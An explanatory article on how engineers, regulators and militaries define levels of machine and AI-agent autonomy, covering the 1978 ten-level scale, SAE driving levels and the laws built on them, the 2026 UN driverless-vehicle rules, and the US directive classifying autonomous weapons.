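# How regulators and research bodies define and measure levels of AI autonomy

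## What a level of autonomy measures

A level of autonomy is a grade for how far a machine works without people. Engineers usually trace the idea to a 1978 study of undersea robots, and many industries now have their own set of levels. In *Spacecraft Autonomy Levels*, Baker and Phillips (2025) found sets for cars, aircraft, drones, factories, surgical robots and telecommunications networks, often numbered from 0 to 5, and proposed six levels for satellites. Regulators and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now use levels too.

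Autonomy levels are numbered similarly across fields, which is misleading because they measure different things. "Level 3" can describe the machine's skill in one scheme, the job of the person beside it in another, and the decisions the machine may take alone in a third.

### Automation, autonomy and AI agents

Automation is a machine doing a task, or part of one, that a person would otherwise do. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human involvement. Baker and Phillips illustrate the difference with a robot vacuum cleaner, which does the same job as any other vacuum cleaner but is autonomous because its owner does not have to direct when and where it vacuums.

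Other writers distinguish automation from autonomy differently. Frizell (2024) does so by scope. Automation carries out a process that programmers have defined, such as holding a car at a set speed, while a fully autonomous car would have to manage all of the driving. The National Academies' *Leveraging Unmanned Systems for Coast Guard Missions* (2020) emphasizes choice, since an autonomous system can work out several courses of action and pick one. Baker and Phillips treat autonomy as a sliding scale from the pure automation of repetitive tasks to complete independence, and decline to define it.

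In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) distinguish two everyday senses of "autonomy". Self-sufficiency is the degree to which something operates without outside help, and a Roomba that cleans a room unaided has it. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A Mars rover tightly controlled by NASA engineers has little of it, however well it copes with the terrain. Regulators tend to use something close to the second sense. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) reviewed policy definitions and found a focus on "decision autonomy", the ability of an AI system to implement decisions without human oversight.

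An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps and takes actions through software tools or machines. When a user asks why a program crashes, a chatbot returns an explanation, while an agent can open the files, run the program, edit the code and run it again until the crash stops. Such agents typically consist of a language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions.

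There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares OpenAI's wording with Anthropic's. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic's definition is based on control and requires the language model to direct its own process and tool use. A fixed script that calls a language model at one step could therefore meet OpenAI's definition but not Anthropic's.

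### The ten-level scale of 1978

In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), Sheridan and Verplank studied how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. According to Johnson and colleagues, the two engineers thought a fully autonomous robot was beyond the technology of the day but wanted some of its benefits. Their ten levels described the design options between human control and full autonomy.

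At level 1 the computer gives no help, and the human takes every decision and action. At level 2 the computer offers a complete set of options, at level 3 it narrows them to a few, and at level 4 it suggests one. The computer begins to act at level 5, where it carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. From level 7 upwards it acts without waiting for the human. It always informs the human at level 7, does so only on request at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 the computer decides everything and ignores the human.

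The definitions of levels 5 and 6 differ only slightly, but the difference is large in practice. If the supervisor doesn't respond, for example because they have fallen asleep, a level 6 machine acts, whereas a level 5 machine does nothing.

Law and policy often use three broader categories. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action before the system takes it. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and step in. With a human out of the loop (some writers say "off"), a person does neither. Level 5 puts the human in the loop, level 6 on it and level 10 out of it. Level 7 is harder to classify because the human learns of each action only after it is over, and so can prevent only later ones. The categories also don't specify how much a system does between approvals. An agent that seeks approval after every mouse click and one that seeks it only after trying several search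 tools both have a human in the loop, and Cihon and colleagues ask which is more autonomous.

The scale was used for many years, and *Driving Into the Future* traces much of the thinking behind the car industry's driving levels to Sheridan's work. Much of this use went beyond the scale's original purpose. Johnson and colleagues point out that the original table's title limited it to "a single elemental decisive step", such as one movement of a mechanical arm. The original also ran to three pages and listed the human's and the computer's actions separately, with arrows between them. The familiar ten-line list keeps mainly the computer's side, and later researchers applied it to whole systems and teams. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that people had taken the published levels more seriously than expected.

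### Four functions, four levels

Sheridan co-wrote a revision, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which splits a task into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so one system can be at four different levels at once.

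The checking of a new hospital patient's medicines makes a convenient example. *AI-Based Automation for Medication Reconciliation*, a review of AI tools for this job, maps it onto the four functions. Staff collect data on what the patient takes, look for discrepancies, decide how to resolve them, and may then update the medication list. Suppose a program does some of this, and suppose the 1978 scale serves for all four functions:

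| Function | What the program does | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Collects and filters pharmacy records with no human involvement | 10 |
| Analysing | Compares the records, and shows its comparison only if the pharmacist asks | 8 |
| Choosing | Suggests one correction, which the pharmacist may reject | 4 |
| Acting | Nothing; the pharmacist edits the patient's list | 1 |

An average of these would be a little under 6, the level at which a machine acts unless somebody vetoes it, even though this program cannot act at all.

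The pharmacist makes the final choice, but only from what the program collected and filtered. Criticizing the ten-level list, Johnson and colleagues argue that it is hard to say who holds the power if the machine that fetches the options can filter them and the human has no other way of knowing what they were. A modest level of automation for choosing may therefore not mean that the human is in control when the level for gathering is high. The revised model's four grades reveal this mismatch, which a single number would not show, but Johnson and colleagues object that the model still leaves out how the functions, and the people and machines performing them, depend on one another.

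Researchers still use the model well outside engineering. *Algorithms in the court* applies it to judges' decisions, with a survey of how fair people think the process would be depending on how much of each stage a computer takes over.

### Three questions

Johnson and colleagues describe a machine at roughly level 6 in three ways. Its level on the scale makes it semi-autonomous. It is fully autonomous in the sense of self-sufficiency, because it can do every part of the task work itself, but it has no autonomy in the sense of self-directedness, because it works entirely at the human's direction and initiative. All three descriptions are correct because they use different meanings of autonomy, so the clarity of a scale depends on how clearly it defines what it measures.

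A level of autonomy can measure what a system can do unaided. Testers find this capability level by giving the system tasks. Cihon and colleagues mention scales that grade AI systems by whether they can finish work that takes a human minutes, hours, days or months.

A scale can instead describe the human's oversight role, which is what the person does while the system runs: operate it, approve its actions, or watch. One set of levels for AI agents ranges from the user as operator at the lowest level to the user as observer at the highest.

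A scale can instead record who has decision authority, the right to make a given decision without asking anyone first. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of AI that keeps computer services running, sets its five levels by the strongest thing a system does without a new human decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly assigns rights across six levels. A system at any level may read data, but it gains the right to use tools only at the third, to take actions at the fourth and to delegate work at the fifth.

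A more capable system can have less authority than a simpler one, so a measure of capability can't stand in for a measure of authority. The survey of computer services describes an agent that chooses its own diagnostic queries but isn't allowed to change anything. It also describes a much simpler controller that has no general ability to diagnose but can carry out one pre-approved repair.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, base a framework for use at the oil company ExxonMobil on the gap between capability and permission. They compare an agent to an employee who can do a job alone but must still ask before doing it. Each agent gets one grade for what it can do and another for what it may do. The first grade sets a ceiling on the second, since nobody should let an agent run a workflow that it cannot manage, but an agent may be given less permission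 than its capability would allow.

The oversight role and decision authority are harder to distinguish, because a person who must approve an action also holds the authority over it. They differ when the role is mainly a formality. For example, a supervisor who has the right to stop a machine but must also watch forty others may not notice when it needs stopping.

None of the three answers covers how much damage a mistake would do, which *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) measures on a separate scale. Designers decide whether a human must approve an action when they set up the oversight, but whether anyone can undo it depends on the action itself.

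### Setting no levels

Some critics would abandon the single scale of autonomy levels altogether. In 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, called levels of autonomy "unproductive" as a scientific basis for a development roadmap. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, quotes that verdict and argues that a single scale from human control to computer control implies that more of one means less of the other, when well-designed machines can offer high levels of both. For example, a surgical robot is highly automated and gives the surgeon finer control over the incision. Shneiderman would plot automation and human control on separate axes.

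The four-function model answers part of this. The robot automates action and leaves decisions to the surgeon, so it can have a separate grade for each without contradiction. Shneiderman replies that even the refined versions treat full automation as the goal. His complaint is about how people read the scales, but it is fair wherever a high grade attracts money or prestige.

Johnson and colleagues raise a more fundamental objection, that autonomy is a relation between a machine, a task and a situation. Almost any machine is fully autonomous at a small enough task. In the DARPA Urban Challenge, a contest for driverless vehicles, some entries could follow a road but could not deal with traffic. They were semi-autonomous at the contest's task, but would have been fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road.

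This is a good argument against giving a machine one level for everything it does, but a much weaker one against a scale that fixes the task first, as the 1978 table and the driving levels do. General-purpose AI agents are hard to place on such a scale because the same agent may book a flight for one task and rewrite a payroll system for the next. A lawmaker can also avoid the problem by attaching duties to a system's use or to a particular kind of decision instead of writing a scale.

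### What depends on the answer

Liability can depend on an agent's level of autonomy. Zheng and colleagues describe how the source of a failure shifts as an agent's permitted level rises. An agent that only advises can mislead the person who then decides. When an agent acts under supervision, the failure is an unwanted action, which the supervisor may be able to reverse. When nobody supervises the individual steps, failures come mostly from how people designed the agent's goals and limits beforehand. At the top level, the source is the organisation that delegated its authority. A scale that measured only capability could not distinguish these cases, because the same agent can operate at several of these levels.

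Approval can also depend on the level of autonomy. In the ExxonMobil process, reviewers first assess what an agent can do and then look for a permitted level at which the risk is acceptable. If even the lowest level is too risky, the project needs a redesign.

How a system should be tested depends on what the scale measures. A capability level requires tests of the machine, while an oversight role also requires tests of the supervisor, because a veto is of little use if the supervisor cannot understand the situation in the time allowed. For decision authority, an auditor would check which permissions the system actually has. Cihon and colleagues expect measures of autonomy to guide phased roll-outs, trials in restricted environments and the choice of a fallback, which determines what happens and who must act when a system can no longer continue safely.

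A high level of autonomy on any scale does not mean that a system is of high quality. Baker and Phillips cite work on space systems that separates autonomy levels, which usually assign roles to humans and machines, from readiness levels, which grade technical maturity. A satellite can be designed to have full authority over its mission and still be years from flying safely.

Levels also influence what researchers work on, which was the Defense Science Board's worry about roadmaps. If the highest level is a machine that needs no people, then removing people counts as progress. Johnson and colleagues would rather engineers worked on machines whose workings people can see and whose behavior they can predict and direct. An engineer could greatly improve all three without raising a machine's level.

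## Driving automation: the SAE levels and the rules built on them

The best-known levels of automation are the six for cars, numbered 0 to 5. SAE International, an engineering association that writes technical standards, introduced them in 2014 in a document called J3016, and designers of scales for AI agents have since borrowed the format. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) helped write it and publishes a technically equivalent version, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which it has marked for revision.

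J3016 is voluntary, and it describes systems without setting requirements for them. It matters because lawmakers have used its levels to decide which cars need a permit and which crashes a company must report. The levels mostly describe the human's oversight role, since they specify which parts of driving the system does and which the human does.

### Five questions

SAE calls the moment-to-moment work of driving the dynamic driving task. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens there, but not choosing a destination or deciding when to travel. The conditions a system is designed for are its operational design domain, or ODD. One system's ODD might be motorways in dry weather, and another's a single university campus. Fallback is a separate job that begins when something fails or the car is about to leave the system's ODD. It ends with either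 a human driving or the car in a "minimal risk condition", meaning a stable stop.

With these terms, five questions are enough to classify any driving feature:

1. Does the system steer or control speed for sustained periods? If it does neither, the feature is at level 0 (no driving automation).
2. Does it do both at the same time? If it does only one, it is at level 1 (driver assistance).
3. Does it also do all of the watching and reacting? If not, it is at level 2 (partial automation).
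4. Can it perform the fallback itself whenever the situation requires one? If not, it is at level 3 (conditional automation).
5. Does it work only within a limited ODD? If so, it is at level 4 (high automation). If it has no such limit, it is at level 5 (full automation).

The word "sustained" in the first question rules out emergency systems. A car that brakes by itself to avoid a pedestrian but otherwise leaves the driving to a human is at level 0, however well it brakes. Adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, is at level 1.

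The third question marks the main boundary. Up to level 2, the human is still the driver, even with their hands off the wheel, because the system can't recognise or respond to everything on the road. From level 3 up, the system performs the whole driving task while it is on, and SAE calls it an automated driving system (ADS).

The fourth question can only be answered yes or no. A level 3 feature that can pull over by itself where there is a clear hard shoulder stays at level 3 if it can't always reach a safe stop without help. SAE International rejects fractions such as 2.5 and phrases such as "partial level 4" because it says they would make it unclear who is responsible for what.

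A Level 5 system must be able to drive wherever and whenever a typically skilled human could within its region of the world. In a white-out snowstorm, it may pull over and wait, as a sensible human would.

A level applies to a feature while it is switched on, not to the car. One car might have level 1 cruise control for country roads, a level 3 feature for motorway traffic jams and a level 4 feature that parks it after everyone has got out. This is one reason SAE recommends against the phrase "automated vehicle".

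### One car at three levels

Suppose that a car is travelling along a motorway with a driving feature on, and that a crash ahead has blocked its lane.

A level 2 feature steers and holds the car's speed, but it may not recognise the crash. The person in the driver's seat has to see it and respond, possibly without any warning. They are still the driver even if they are looking at their phone and not doing the job properly.

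At level 3 the same person is a "fallback-ready user", who doesn't need to supervise the driving. The system has to detect that it can't get past the crash, alert the person and keep driving for at least several seconds while they take over to steer around it. They also have to notice obvious mechanical trouble, such as broken suspension, even if no alert sounds. If they never respond to an alert, the car may come to a stop in its lane. SAE calls this a failure mitigation strategy and doesn't count it as fallback, so it doesn't raise the feature to level 4.

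At level 4 the person is a passenger and may be asleep. If the system can't continue, it has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself, perhaps by stopping on the hard shoulder. When the motorway ends, it may prompt the passenger to drive the rest of the way, but if the passenger stays asleep, it must still stop the car safely. The system also gains some decision authority, since a level 4 feature may delay switching off when the human requests it, whereas features at levels 2 and 3 switch off immediately.

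All three features could use the same cameras, computer and steering motor. The level 2 version might even avoid more crashes without the driver's help than the level 3 version. Their levels depend on which jobs the manufacturer designed the system to take on, and therefore which jobs the person can stop doing.

### Design intent, not skill

Manufacturers assign levels to their own features. According to SAE International, no set of tests could conclusively establish a feature's level, because the level reflects what the designers intended. Poor performance doesn't automatically change it, so a feature designed for level 5 remains level 5 even if it can't handle a particular road. Likewise, a fallback-ready user who improperly falls asleep is still the fallback-ready user.

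A higher level does not mean that a feature is more skilled or safer. Driverless shuttles that run between airport terminals on enclosed tracks have been at level 4 for decades, yet a level 3 feature for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build. SAE acknowledges that it merged two separate axes, the division of roles and the ODD, into one set of numbers for simplicity. An accurate description of a feature at levels 1 to 4 therefore has to give both its level and its ODD.

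SAE says its levels name categories and imply no order of merit, sophistication or deployment, and its standard offers "category" as an alternative to "level". Critics object that people still read the numbers as a ranking of progress, with level 5 at the top. Shneiderman makes the broader complaint that autonomy scales make full automation look like the goal.

The answer is right about the definitions but hard for readers to keep in mind. The levels do have an order, because each step from 0 to 4 moves another job from the human to the system, and the step to 5 removes the limits on where the system can do those jobs. But people are wrong to infer that a higher-level system drives better. Letters or plain names would have made that mistake less likely.

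SAE avoids the word "autonomous". Roboticists used it for systems with both the ability and the authority to make decisions independently, which Johnson and colleagues treat as two separate senses of autonomy. Over time, the word became a loose synonym for "automated". SAE adds that even the most advanced driving system isn't self-governing, since it follows its algorithms and obeys its users.

Some of the standard's vagueness is deliberate. *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (SAE International, 2021), an interview about the latest revision, compares J3016 to a constitution that other task forces follow when they write more specific definitions. The criticisms have still continued, and *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026), a journal article, covers them and the scheme's evolution.

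### Rules that use the numbers

The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) hosts WP.29, the forum in which governments agree on common rules for vehicles. One of these rules, Regulation 171, covers systems that steer and control speed while the driver supervises. A draft from UNECE (2024) classifies them as SAE level 2. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's database of law, such systems never replace the driver, so the driver remains responsible for controlling the car.

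China also uses numbered levels. Its 2026 national standard, GB 44721, sets safety requirements for levels 3 and 4, according to *Automated Driving Roles*, a glossary that compares the terms in different countries' laws.

UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, was the first binding international rule for level 3 driving. It covers automated lane keeping, in which a driver activates a system that then steers and controls speed without further input. The rule originally limited speed to 60 km/h. A 2022 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed automatic lane changes. The regulation in effect writes part of the operational design domain (ODD) into law by restricting the system to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic.

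The system also has to check that the driver is available, and it issues a "transition demand" when the driver must take over. If nobody responds, the car must bring itself to a stop, normally starting no sooner than ten seconds after the demand began. J3016 allows a level 3 feature to have this kind of fallback but doesn't require it. In September 2026 a UNECE working party adopted amendments to the rule, including some on manufacturers' safety management, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a database of vehicle rules.

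Attaching duties to a level gives companies a reason to prefer a lower one. Philip Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon University engineer who works on automated vehicle safety, calls one result the "Level 2 loophole". A company testing a car that will eventually drive itself puts a safety driver behind the wheel and describes the car as level 2 because the driver is supervising. It thereby avoids rules that begin at level 3, such as California's testing permits. Other people on the road are exposed to an unfinished automated driving system whichever level the company reports.

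J3016 explicitly rejects this reasoning. A feature that its designers intend for level 4 is also level 4 during testing, even though a test driver has to supervise it. But this rule is hard to enforce, because the level depends on an intention that the manufacturer itself states and no test can verify.

A company can also say that the finished product will be at level 2. Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles this in 2020 about City Streets, a feature that some customers were already trying out and that Tesla sold as part of a package called Full Self-Driving. If Tesla really intended the finished feature to be at level 2, J3016 supports its classification, and Koopman's objection must be to the rule that relies on J3016.

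In *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (2023), Koopman and the law professor William Widen proposed replacing the SAE levels with four modes for deciding who is liable after a crash: testing, autonomous, supervisory and conventional. A car being tested falls under the testing mode, whatever level its developer is aiming for. The supervisory mode covers cases where a human and a computer share responsibility for the driving, which SAE splits between levels 2 and 3.

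A regulator can also keep the SAE levels and shrink the loophole by applying a duty to both level 2 systems and automated driving systems (levels 3 to 5). Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, points to an order from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that requires companies to report certain crashes involving either kind of system, so a company can't avoid the order by calling its car level 2.

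### Britain's two kinds of user

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets two requirements for a self-driving car instead of using numbered levels. The car must be designed to travel without a person controlling it, or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. The first requirement puts the boundary close to SAE's line between levels 2 and 3. The second concerns performance, which J3016 leaves out and which the government must judge before it authorises a car. The Act ties that judgement to safety principles meant to make self-driving cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

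The next question under the Act is whether the journey needs somebody on board who could drive. If it does, that person is the "user-in-charge", who is in a position to control the car but is not controlling it. *Automated Driving Roles* explains that, with some exceptions, the user-in-charge cannot be prosecuted for how the car drives while the feature is on. An "authorised self-driving entity" is responsible for the car's behaviour. This named body must supply information to regulators and can face civil sanctions or lose its authorisation.

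In a "no-user-in-charge" journey, nobody on board is the user-in-charge. A licensed operator must detect and deal with problems during the trip, such as a breakdown, while the self-driving entity remains responsible for how the car drives.

These categories don't match SAE's levels one for one. A motorway feature that needs a driver for the last few miles could have a user-in-charge at either level 3 or level 4. The British scheme groups the two because its main purpose is to establish who is responsible for the driving, and in either case a person who isn't driving shouldn't be prosecuted for it. Whether the car can always stop safely by itself still matters in deciding whether to authorise it. The full authorisation scheme has not yet begun.

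Other places assign responsibility differently. Florida law treats the driving system as the vehicle's operator while it is on. In Nevada, the operator is the person who caused the system to engage, even if that person is not in the vehicle. A car using the same level 4 feature could therefore have a different legal operator in each state. J3016 can't resolve this difference and isn't meant to, since SAE describes the standard's roles as technical, not legal.

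### The global rules of 2026

On June 24, 2026, WP.29 adopted what UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two parallel texts because countries belong to different treaties. Regulation 185 is for members of a 1958 agreement, who accept one another's vehicle approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 is for members of a 1998 agreement, including the United States, who must each adopt it into their own law.

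Regulation 185 is not in force yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30, and they have six months to object. The regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the agreement's members object.

Global Technical Regulation 26 has no direct effect on manufacturers until countries act on it. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that a country may adopt all or part of the text, and must tell WP.29 why if it finds that it can't. Canada is likely to update its vehicle standards in the coming years, according to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026).

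Work on both texts started from the SAE levels, and a 2019 framework document covered systems at level 3 and above. The finished rules use their own categories, described in *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article by the vehicle cybersecurity company Autocrypt. An ADSF-1 feature needs a "fallback user" who will take control when the system requests it, while an ADSF-2 feature is designed to work without one.

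This resembles the line between levels 3 and 4, but the UN requires the fallback user to be inside the vehicle, whereas SAE also allows a remote one. A delivery van with nobody on board and a fallback-ready user in a control room could be level 3 under J3016, but it wouldn't fit the UN's definition of ADSF-1. The UN text also requires an ADSF-1 vehicle to bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition" if the user doesn't respond.

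That requirement makes the two categories harder to tell apart, since both kinds of vehicle must be able to stop without human help, and the drafters have struggled with the distinction. SAE International's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an April proposal, objected to draft guidance suggesting that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard for stopping. Its replacement text specified that both kinds must aim to stop in a safe place after leaving their ODD. Four days later another proposal, UNECE's *ADS* (2026), recommended deleting a related explanation because the group hadn't fully explored how the two kinds' fallbacks would differ.

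Neither category grades a system's safety, so manufacturers have to show separately that their system is safe. UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the rules as relying less on pass-or-fail tests than on other evidence. A manufacturer needs a safety management system, which covers how the company finds and controls risks, and a safety case, a documented argument that the feature is safe within its ODD. After the vehicle goes on sale, the manufacturer must keep monitoring it and report dangerous events.

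The benchmark is a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports supports this in general but considers it insufficient without objective criteria for measuring whether a system has met it. It also warns that in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a safety case could become a paperwork exercise unless somebody independent assesses it. This is a real drawback of abandoning simple tests, because a regulator that approves a safety case needs the expertise to find its weak points, and the choice between ADSF-1 and ADSF-2 gives it little help.

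The EU has gone furthest towards writing rules for particular uses. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) sets requirements for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space. The speed limit is 30 km/h, and the feature may normally switch on or off only in a parking space or a designated handover area. If the manufacturer's ODD doesn't allow occupants, the feature must be able to operate only when no person or animal is inside. The European Commission's earlier rules capped registrations of fully automated vehicles at 1,500 a year for each vehicle type, and the Commission chose valet parking as the first use for which to lift the cap.

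A narrow use like this makes much of the SAE classification unnecessary. The authority knows where the car will be and how fast it can go, so it can test for specific hazards, such as an object just beyond the bottom of a ramp. But each new use requires new rules.

### What drivers believe

A division of roles works only if the human knows about it. Bocharov (2021) lists two opposite risks at level 2. The system may be so poor that the driver constantly has to intervene, or so good that the driver stops paying attention. The second risk is a problem for any scheme based on roles, because improving the system can make the human less able to perform their role.

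Product names add to the confusion. For *What's in a name?* (Teoh, 2020), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed about 2,000 drivers. It gave them the names of level 2 systems, without the manufacturers' names, and asked what would be safe to do while using each one. For Tesla's Autopilot, 48% thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or less for each of the other four names. About 6% thought a nap would be safe with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others.

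All five systems were at the same level, so the name alone changed what people thought the systems could do. The survey measured first impressions, and owners who have used a system for months may understand its limits better. The results are stronger evidence against the marketing than against J3016, which discourages terms such as "self-driving" and expects manufacturers to explain a feature's limits, such as in the owner's manual.

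Still, SAE's definition makes the problem easy to overlook, because it bases the human's role on the system's design and instructions, regardless of what people actually do. A level 2 feature would still be level 2 if half of the car's owners misunderstood their role.

### The takeover problem

Level 3 has its own difficulty because people can stop watching the road but are expected to take over on request, possibly at high speed and in the situation that the system couldn't handle. J3016 requires the request to come early enough for the person to respond appropriately, but the only figure it gives is "at least several seconds".

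In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton measured how long drivers take to resume control from an automated driving feature when there is no emergency. They tested 26 drivers in a simulator, prompting them to take over sometimes while the drivers were watching the system and sometimes while they were reading. Drivers took about 2 to 26 seconds when only watching, with a median of 4.6 seconds, and about 3 to 21 seconds when reading, with a median of 6.1 seconds.

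The medians fit within the ten seconds that Regulation 157 allows, but the slowest drivers needed more than twice that. Some of them were probably slow because nothing was urgent, so the study doesn't show that they would have crashed. Still, a designer shouldn't plan around the typical driver, because six seconds would have been too short for about half of the people who were reading.

A driver can also respond quickly but badly, by grabbing the wheel before understanding what is happening. The 2026 UN rules try to address this by requiring the system to verify that the user is ready before it hands over control. As adopted, they require the fallback user to be correctly seated, able to drive and in contact with the steering control before the system finishes switching off.

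Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council want more than that, according to GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the changes they proposed in September and October 2026. The user would have to demonstrate an appropriate response to the handover. Any film or game that the car provides and allows only because it is driving itself would stop as soon as the handover began. The system would give up control gradually and could take back full control if the user wasn't driving safely.

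If there were too little time for a proper handover, the system would move the car to a mitigated risk condition instead of attempting one. Under these proposals, an ADSF-1 feature would rely on its fallback user to continue a journey, but would rely on them much less to prevent a crash.

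## Weapons: the operator's role and the dispute over definitions

The US military also sorts machines by what a person does while they run, but its classes depend on who chooses the target. A missile that navigates and steers itself onto a ship can belong to the least autonomous class, as long as a person chose the ship. The Department of Defense first issued this policy, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012. The latest public version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), has no numbered levels.

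### Three classes of weapon

A semi-autonomous weapon, once activated, is meant to attack only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. By itself, it may still search for possible targets, alert the operator to them, rank the selected ones, control when to fire and home in on them.

An autonomous weapon, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The directive counts operator-supervised weapons as autonomous even though they are designed to let operators step in and stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable. Roughly, semi-autonomous weapons have a human in the loop, operator-supervised ones have a human on the loop, and other autonomous weapons have neither.

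Whether a use is semi-autonomous or autonomous depends largely on what counts as a specific group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts, but a model of tank does not. If an officer fires a missile at a flotilla that a patrol aircraft has just found, the use is semi-autonomous, even though the missile picks which of the ships to hit. If the officer instead sends the missile to search a strait and attack any ship of a certain model, the use is autonomous because the missile selects the target.

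Some "fire and forget" missiles lock on to a target only after launch. The directive counts them as semi-autonomous if crews use tactics that maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the chosen targets, so the classification depends partly on how people use the missile. The physicist Mark Gubrud objected to this category in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2015, arguing that it lets weapons hunt and identify targets on their own without the approval that autonomous weapons need. The 2023 version of the directive keeps the category.

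### Who has to approve

Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins and again before they enter service. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both approvals. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first approval and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second.

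At the first review, the officials check that the design allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area its operators intended, or else stop or ask for more input. They also require a preliminary legal review and a plan for realistic tests. By the second review, the developers must have demonstrated much of this and shown that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it starts behaving in unintended ways.

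Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, by attacking equipment ("materiel") during an attack that is too fast or too large for people to handle;
- operator-supervised weapons that attack equipment to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
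- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as a radio jammer might against a drone.

Exempt weapons still need ordinary testing and a legal review. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the senior review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need. The defense authorization act for 2026 requires that Congress be notified of any waiver.

A weapon's approval may no longer cover it if engineers substantially change its algorithms or commanders want to use it against new kinds of target. This matters for weapons that use AI because a software update can change what they attack without changing their hardware.

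The directive doesn't ban any class of weapon, and no class requires a human to approve each shot. The classes mainly determine who must approve a weapon before anyone uses it. A US government white paper from 2018 calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right amount of human judgement varies with the weapon and the kind of warfare.

### A missile defence that fires by itself

Ships have carried automatic guns against incoming missiles since the 1970s, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. The American Phalanx, for example, can detect, track and fire at a missile without waiting for anyone. Small changes to how such a system works can change its class, its need for a senior review, or both:

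| How the system works | Class | Senior review? |
|---|---|---|
| The crew selects each incoming missile, and the system has no other mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
| The system selects missiles attacking a crewed ship, and the crew can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| The same system defends a radar station with no staff | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
| The same system defends the ship by shooting at people | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes |
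| The system selects missiles attacking the ship, and nobody can stop it | Autonomous | Yes |

A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes counts as autonomous for the review, even if its crew never plans to use the autonomous mode. SAE's driving levels, by contrast, apply to a feature only while it is on. The military rule is more cautious, and it closes the loophole of calling a weapon semi-autonomous because a person currently chooses the targets.

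The exemption for defensive weapons is sensible where a human veto would come too late to save the ship. But it also relies on supervision in the situation where supervision is hardest, and a crew that is able to stop a weapon may not know that it should. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. A Defense Science Board review later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its crews had learned to trust it.

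The definition concerns what the design allows operators to do, so it doesn't cover this problem. SAE's levels have a similar weakness with inattentive drivers. The directive does more to compensate by requiring training, understandable controls and realistic tests, but these requirements are separate from the classification.

### The overdue update

President Trump ordered a revision of the directive in June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defense secretary, 90 days to update it, until September 3, and requires the secretary to review it every year. No revision appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 text is the latest available.

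The memorandum does not specify new classes. It calls for the "deliberate adoption" of AI systems that respect the chain of command, while its broader policy is to speed up adoption and remove barriers to it. Those aims could conflict in the revision, particularly over how many weapons need a senior review.

Outside the government, people disagree about what the definitions should cover. A July 2026 article in Just Security, an online journal of law and security, argues that people routinely confuse the existing classes and that the update should tighten them rather than replace them. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, goes further and argues that the definition should include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, as well as the drone or missile that hits them.

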